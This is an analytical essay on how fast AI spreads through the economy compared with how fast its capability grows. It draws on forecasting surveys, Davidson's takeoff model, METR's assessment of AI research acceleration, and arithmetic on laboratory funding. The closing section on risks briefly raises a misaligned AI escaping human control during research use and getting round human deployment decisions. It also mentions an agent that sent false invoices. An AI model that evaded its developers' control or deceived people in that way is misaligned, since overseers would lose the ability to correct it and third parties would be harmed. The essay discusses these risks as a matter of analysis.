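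In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how long a software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, and a model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. Experts and superforecasters had both raised their estimates of AI's importance by 2040 since the previous summer. Superforecasters, who had started lower, raised theirs about twice as much.

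Spending is a closer measure of adoption than benchmark scores are. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* scored a set of forecasts for 2025 and found the median about right on benchmarks but too low on AI companies' revenue growth, even though most of the forecasters already expected human-level AI fairly soon.

More capable AI would not necessarily change the economic forecasts much. Economists who assumed rapid progress raised their forecast for 2025–29 by only 0.8 percentage points a year. Metaculus forecasters, who could take the autumn's advances into account, expect employment in 2035 to be about 2% below its 2025 level. Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reported that they expected a fall of about 3% in the first round, in spring 2026. If AI stopped improving on benchmarks, they would expect a rise of 0.7%.

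### Would fewer managers mean more AI-driven management?

The Metaculus question on general managers is the most relevant to management. The median forecast is that their employment will fall by about 5% by 2035, compared with slightly less for all jobs and about 10% for software developers. The range for managers runs from an 18% fall to an 8% rise, so forecasters evidently don't expect AI to replace most managers within a decade.

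However, the number of managers is a poor measure of AI-driven management. The number could stay the same if every shop manager took advice from a chatbot. It might barely change even if software wrote every rota, because owners would still want a person to answer for the results. It could also fall for unrelated reasons, such as chains buying up independent shops. A forecast of 5% fewer managers is therefore compatible with either the 9% or the 30% of jobs in the 2036 scenarios.

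## What does the speed of diffusion imply for AI takeoff?

Slow diffusion would delay a takeoff in economic output much more than a takeoff in AI capability. A few AI companies can automate their own research without waiting for other businesses to change, but economic output can't grow several times faster until AI does much of the work in most industries.

In a capability takeoff, AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In an economic takeoff, AI's effect on output goes from small to transformative. The two can be years apart. In September 2026, Lambert called AI "still a rounding error in everyday life" (*When will average people feel AI's impact?*). Two months later METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was developing AI at about twice its historical pace.

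AI laboratories face few of the obstacles that slow adoption at other firms. Their staff know what AI can do, their work is already on computers, and their owners believe in the product.

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three claims that many people in AI safety accept together: that AI will soon speed up its own development, that this will quickly lead to superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task), and that superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. Evidence on diffusion bears mainly on the third claim. Someone could consistently accept the first two and still expect most firms to take 20 years to change.

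### Why transformation might take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI, like electricity, will transform the economy over decades. Narayanan's World Bank slides of the same title divide this process into four stages: invention of new methods, innovation in products, early adoption, and adaptation by organisations and laws. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model raises only the first. Even if a model can plan a perfect rota, someone still has to build it into a product, a shop owner has to learn to use it, and a chain has to decide who can overrule it.

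Narayanan and Kapoor also think slow adoption holds back capability, because AI has to learn some things from use. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because each version had to drive on real roads to gather data for the next. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on their essay, contrasts this with AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any human within hours by playing itself.

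AI research is probably closer to chess than to driving, since experiments run on computers and many give measurable results. A manager may need months to find out whether a new policy on lateness works, which makes management more like driving.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to AI that improves itself, arguing that better technical design can't remove bottlenecks outside the system, such as laws or old institutions. They add that a breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, so the best test is data on adoption and its effects. But in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through self-improvement. This exception is very important because other forecasters expect such a discontinuity within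 about a year.

*Lab vs. Life* suggests two reasons AI might spread faster than earlier technologies. Firms that adopt it early may take business from those that don't, though past evidence suggests this would be slow, since new factories of all kinds add only about 2% of manufacturing jobs a year. The more promising reason is that AI may adapt itself to a job, whereas factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, because AI can do some of the reorganising itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues more generally that gradual early effects don't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

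### What still limits growth when intelligence is cheap

The economist Tyler Cowen reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If intelligence becomes cheap, growth depends on whatever is still scarce, such as energy, permits, clinical trials and people willing to change how they work. Large parts of the economy, including government, health care and education, are slow to change. Cowen has guessed that AI will add about half a percentage point a year to growth, which would make output after 40 years about 22% higher than it would be without AI.

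A formula shows how strong this effect can be. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and leaves the rest alone, then:

total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k)

As k grows without limit, s/k approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1 ÷ (1 − s). Suppose a chain needs 100 days to open a new shop: 90 for planning, paperwork and hiring, and 10 for building work. If AI did the first 90 days' work instantly, the shop would still take 10 days to open, so speeding up that work can make the whole process at most ten times faster.

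| Share of work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI does it ten times faster | Limit if AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Once AI is very fast, the last few human steps limit the overall speed. Narayanan expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. He points out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, yet they release products only moderately faster.

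The share of the whole economy's work that AI speeds up, s, depends on diffusion as well as capability. Suppose AI can do 90% of the work in any firm that has reorganised around it. In the scenarios for 2036, such firms have between 9% and 30% of jobs, so AI would speed up between 8% and 27% of all work. Even if AI did that work instantly, output would be at most 1.09 to 1.37 times what it would otherwise be. A gain of 37% over ten years is about 3.2% a year on top of normal growth, which would be extraordinary for a rich country but far from an economy that doubles every year. If AI could do all the work in these firms instead of 90%, the higher limit would rise only to 1.43 times.

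These limits assume that the economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions. That is reasonable for the steps in opening one shop, but less so for rival firms, because customers don't need the slow firms if the fast ones can serve them. Output could therefore grow by more than the formula allows. People can also redesign a process to avoid its slowest step, for instance by taking over shops that are already fitted out. The weak-link argument is therefore most convincing where nobody can avoid the slow step, as with a legal approval or a drug trial that has to follow patients for two years.

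### Fast capability and slower deployment

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, covers both kinds of takeoff in one framework. His model treats AI capability as the product of computing power and better algorithms. More spending improves both, and AI does a growing share of the research.

Davidson measured capability takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He put the chance of this taking less than a year at 25%, less than three years at 50%, and less than ten years at 80%. These estimates were tentative and depended on how much computing power human-level AI would need. When he assumed that it would need about 100,000 times less than his median estimate, the chance of a takeoff in under a year rose to 40%.

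He expected actual use to lag behind. If developers align AI, meaning that it does what people intend, he thought its use would take about ten years to grow from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%. His reasons were the usual delays with new technology, resistance from workers and organisations that AI would replace, and caution about letting machines make decisions.

On an S-shaped curve, going from 20% to 95% in ten years requires a slope of 0.43. The share of American firms using any AI is rising at a slope of about 0.50, so ten years looks plausible if deep use spreads nearly as fast as first use. In the 2036 scenario where AI does much of the managing, the slope is 0.26, and the same rise would take about 17 years. In the scenario where AI only gives advice, it would take almost 40.

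Davidson also gave reasons why deployment could be sudden. A laboratory with very good AI might keep it for research instead of selling it, then release far better systems all at once. Those systems might also be able to persuade regulators and customers to accept them.

He also argues that if capability rises from 20% to 100% of tasks in a few years, firms won't have time to reorganise around partial automation, so partial automation will be less useful than it looks. A gift shop might skip the software that writes rotas and tracks lateness, and later hand the manager's whole job to an AI that keeps its own records. Slow progress through the early levels of AI-driven management would then be a poor guide to how fast the last one spreads. However, the shop would still need an owner who trusted the AI, and someone to take legal responsibility for it.

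Davidson's framework also gives a check on the weak-link formula for AI research. He estimated that automating 20% of the field's cognitive tasks would make research about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% about 1.8 times as fast. The formula limits these speedups to 1.25 and 1.67 times. His slightly higher figures imply that extra work on the automated tasks can make up for some of the work that AI can't do.

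### Does large revenue come first?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that AI will generate large revenues before growth becomes explosive, because firms will pay for useful AI even if it falls a little short of replacing people. On this view, yearly AI revenue should reach tens of trillions of dollars in the years before the economy begins to double annually. People who expect a more sudden takeoff think AI will have a much smaller effect beforehand.

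Revenue can then be evidence for one view over the other. Suppose that on the sudden view, AI's yearly revenue before takeoff is equally likely to peak in any of the six tenfold steps between $10 million and $10 trillion. Once revenue passes $1 billion, two of the six steps are ruled out. Passing $1 billion was almost certain on the gradual view but had only a four in six chance on the sudden view, so the odds shift towards the gradual view by a factor of 1.5. Once revenue passes $100 billion, only two steps are left and the total factor is 3.

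Critics reply that a sudden takeoff could come from a different kind of AI, so the prospect of one implies nothing about how much chatbots will earn beforehand. Translation alone is an industry worth tens of billions of dollars a year, and few people would have denied that software could take $1 billion of work like that. The critics' reply is fair if today's methods can't lead to a takeoff, but weaker if the automated researchers of the next few years are built directly on today's models, because chatbots and the takeoff would then come from the same technology.

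Christiano now sees a potential AI takeover within six to 12 months and wants developers to pause, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). AI could not plausibly be earning tens of trillions of dollars by then. Davidson allowed for something like this in 2023, when he estimated a roughly 15% chance that AI able to disempower humanity would arrive before AI added $3 trillion a year to the economy.

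### The November 2026 forecast

The AI Futures Project now expects a capability takeoff to begin in 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive that year if nobody deliberately slows development much. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

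Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, said anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI sped up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Under the weak-link formula, AI would have to do at least 41% of the research work to produce this speed-up.

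They then estimated the arrival date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |

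The agreement between these dates is less reassuring than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on evidence from one company over a short period. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it is ambiguous.

Anthropic's own statements support this. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration (quoted in Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The threshold is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

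*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the most detailed reply. Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first but changed his mind about what they imply. One of his objections is that Anthropic has probably increased the computing power it uses for experiments, which could explain much of the acceleration. In a model he cites, doubling that power relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times faster with no extra help from AI.

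Tadepalli also doubts what researchers report about their own speed. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said AI made them up to 12 times faster. He calculates that even a sevenfold gain would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to avoid going back from its latest AI to an older model, GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40% of staff or 30% of computing power, which implies a gain of only about 1.3 times. That figure understates the total gain from AI because it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed.

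Tadepalli's other main objection, and the one that matters most for diffusion, is that METR's evidence concerns AI research, so it can't show how quickly an automated AI researcher would become better than people at everything else. Other work may require data that laboratories don't have. If AI can learn to manage only by managing, slow adoption would also delay its ability to manage. That delay might be short, though, because a laboratory could pay experienced managers to teach its models, or it could set up a few hundred shops like Andon Market. Neither would require most firms to take part.

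Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a position in between. He now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he did before, and thinks progress is somewhat more likely to keep accelerating after that. Progress at Anthropic doubled without faster growth in the computing power used for training, which counts against the most extreme view, that extra research labour barely helps without extra computing power. But computing power could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and he thinks it "could still go either way".

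Even if Lifland and colleagues are right about what AI will be able to do, its spread through the economy could take longer. Suppose AI were doing 20% of all economic tasks by the end of 2027, which is far more than it does now. On Davidson's ten-year estimate, it would reach 95% at the end of 2037.

### Could slow adoption starve the laboratories?

Diffusion also affects AI capability because laboratories spend the revenue from firms on computing power. More computing power produces better models, which more firms want to buy. If firms adopt AI slowly, laboratories have less to spend unless investors make up the difference.

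Investors have been willing to put large sums into Anthropic. The company sold about $81 billion of shares in November 2026, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), and the first day's trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion. At that price, selling another 5% of the company would raise almost $90 billion.

How long such sums would last depends on how fast costs and revenue grow. Suppose a laboratory earns $50 billion a year, spends all of it on computing, and wants three times as much computing power each year. Davidson cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, which is a gain of 32% a year. The bill would then grow about 2.3-fold each year:

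| Year | Computing bill | Total shortfall so far if revenue doubles every year | Total shortfall so far if revenue grows by half every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $114 billion | $14 billion | $39 billion |
| 2 | $258 billion | $72 billion | $185 billion |
| 3 | $588 billion | $260 billion | $604 billion |

If revenue doubles, $81 billion would cover the first two years. If it grows more slowly, the money would run out early in the second year. The starting figures are made up, and the example ignores salaries and the cost of serving customers, but the shortfall would grow under any plan in which costs rise faster than revenue. Investors can cover that shortfall for one to three years, after which they need either much more revenue or much more confidence in the plan.

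Diffusion would have to be fairly deep by the third year. Davidson estimated that AI adding $3 trillion a year would correspond to automating about 6% of cognitive tasks. If laboratories collected a fifth of that value, their $600 billion would roughly cover the third year's bill for this one company. By comparison, Americans used AI during 5.2% of their working hours in early 2026, and AI did only part of the work in those hours.

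However, AI revenue can keep growing even if firms such as bakeries spend nothing on AI, because programmers and other heavy users can keep spending more. About half of the recent growth in the use of ChatGPT Enterprise came from organisations that already had it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) used revenue as one of three ways to forecast when AI would replace programmers at a leading AI company, and got similar dates from all three, so revenue has not obviously lagged behind capability so far.

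A shortage of money would probably slow progress rather than stop it. If the model Tadepalli cites holds for decreases in computing power as well as increases, halving a laboratory's computing power for experiments would slow its progress by about a fifth. Having less computing power for training would slow it further. Laboratories could keep more of their chips for research by selling less, but that would reduce their revenue further.

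Slow adoption matters much more if takeoff is still many years away. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the money already raised may be enough to reach it. If it takes until 2035, investors would have to see large revenue from ordinary firms long before then to keep funding the research, and a few years of weak revenue could delay it further.

### What slow diffusion would not delay

Slow diffusion would delay most of AI's effects on living standards, wages and jobs. For example, a cure that AI discovered in 2028 would still have to pass trials and reach hospitals. Slow diffusion would also delay AI-driven management in ordinary firms and give workers and lawmakers more time to adjust.

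Slow diffusion would do little to delay risks that need only one capable system or a few users. A criminal group could use AI to attack a bank before the rest of the economy had reorganised. Lifland and colleagues warn that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the model itself. A misaligned system might try to escape human control while its developer was still using it only for research. Davidson expected that if developers fail to align AI, its impact could grow faster than its capability, because human decisions about deployment would limit the AI only until it could get round them.

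Slow diffusion could make some risks worse. When many firms use weak AI, they discover its faults while the damage is small, as when a trial agent sent strangers false invoices. If firms wait, their first real experience of AI may be with much stronger systems. Governments may also feel less urgency if AI has barely changed the economy, even while the technology is changing quickly in laboratories.

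Narayanan and Kapoor argue for calm partly because people can set rules and refuse to buy AI when it is deployed. But a laboratory that uses its own models to build better ones sells nothing at that stage, so customers cannot refuse. Narayanan accepts that people could lose control of AI through fully autonomous self-improvement, and he thinks regulating that would be better than limiting computing power.
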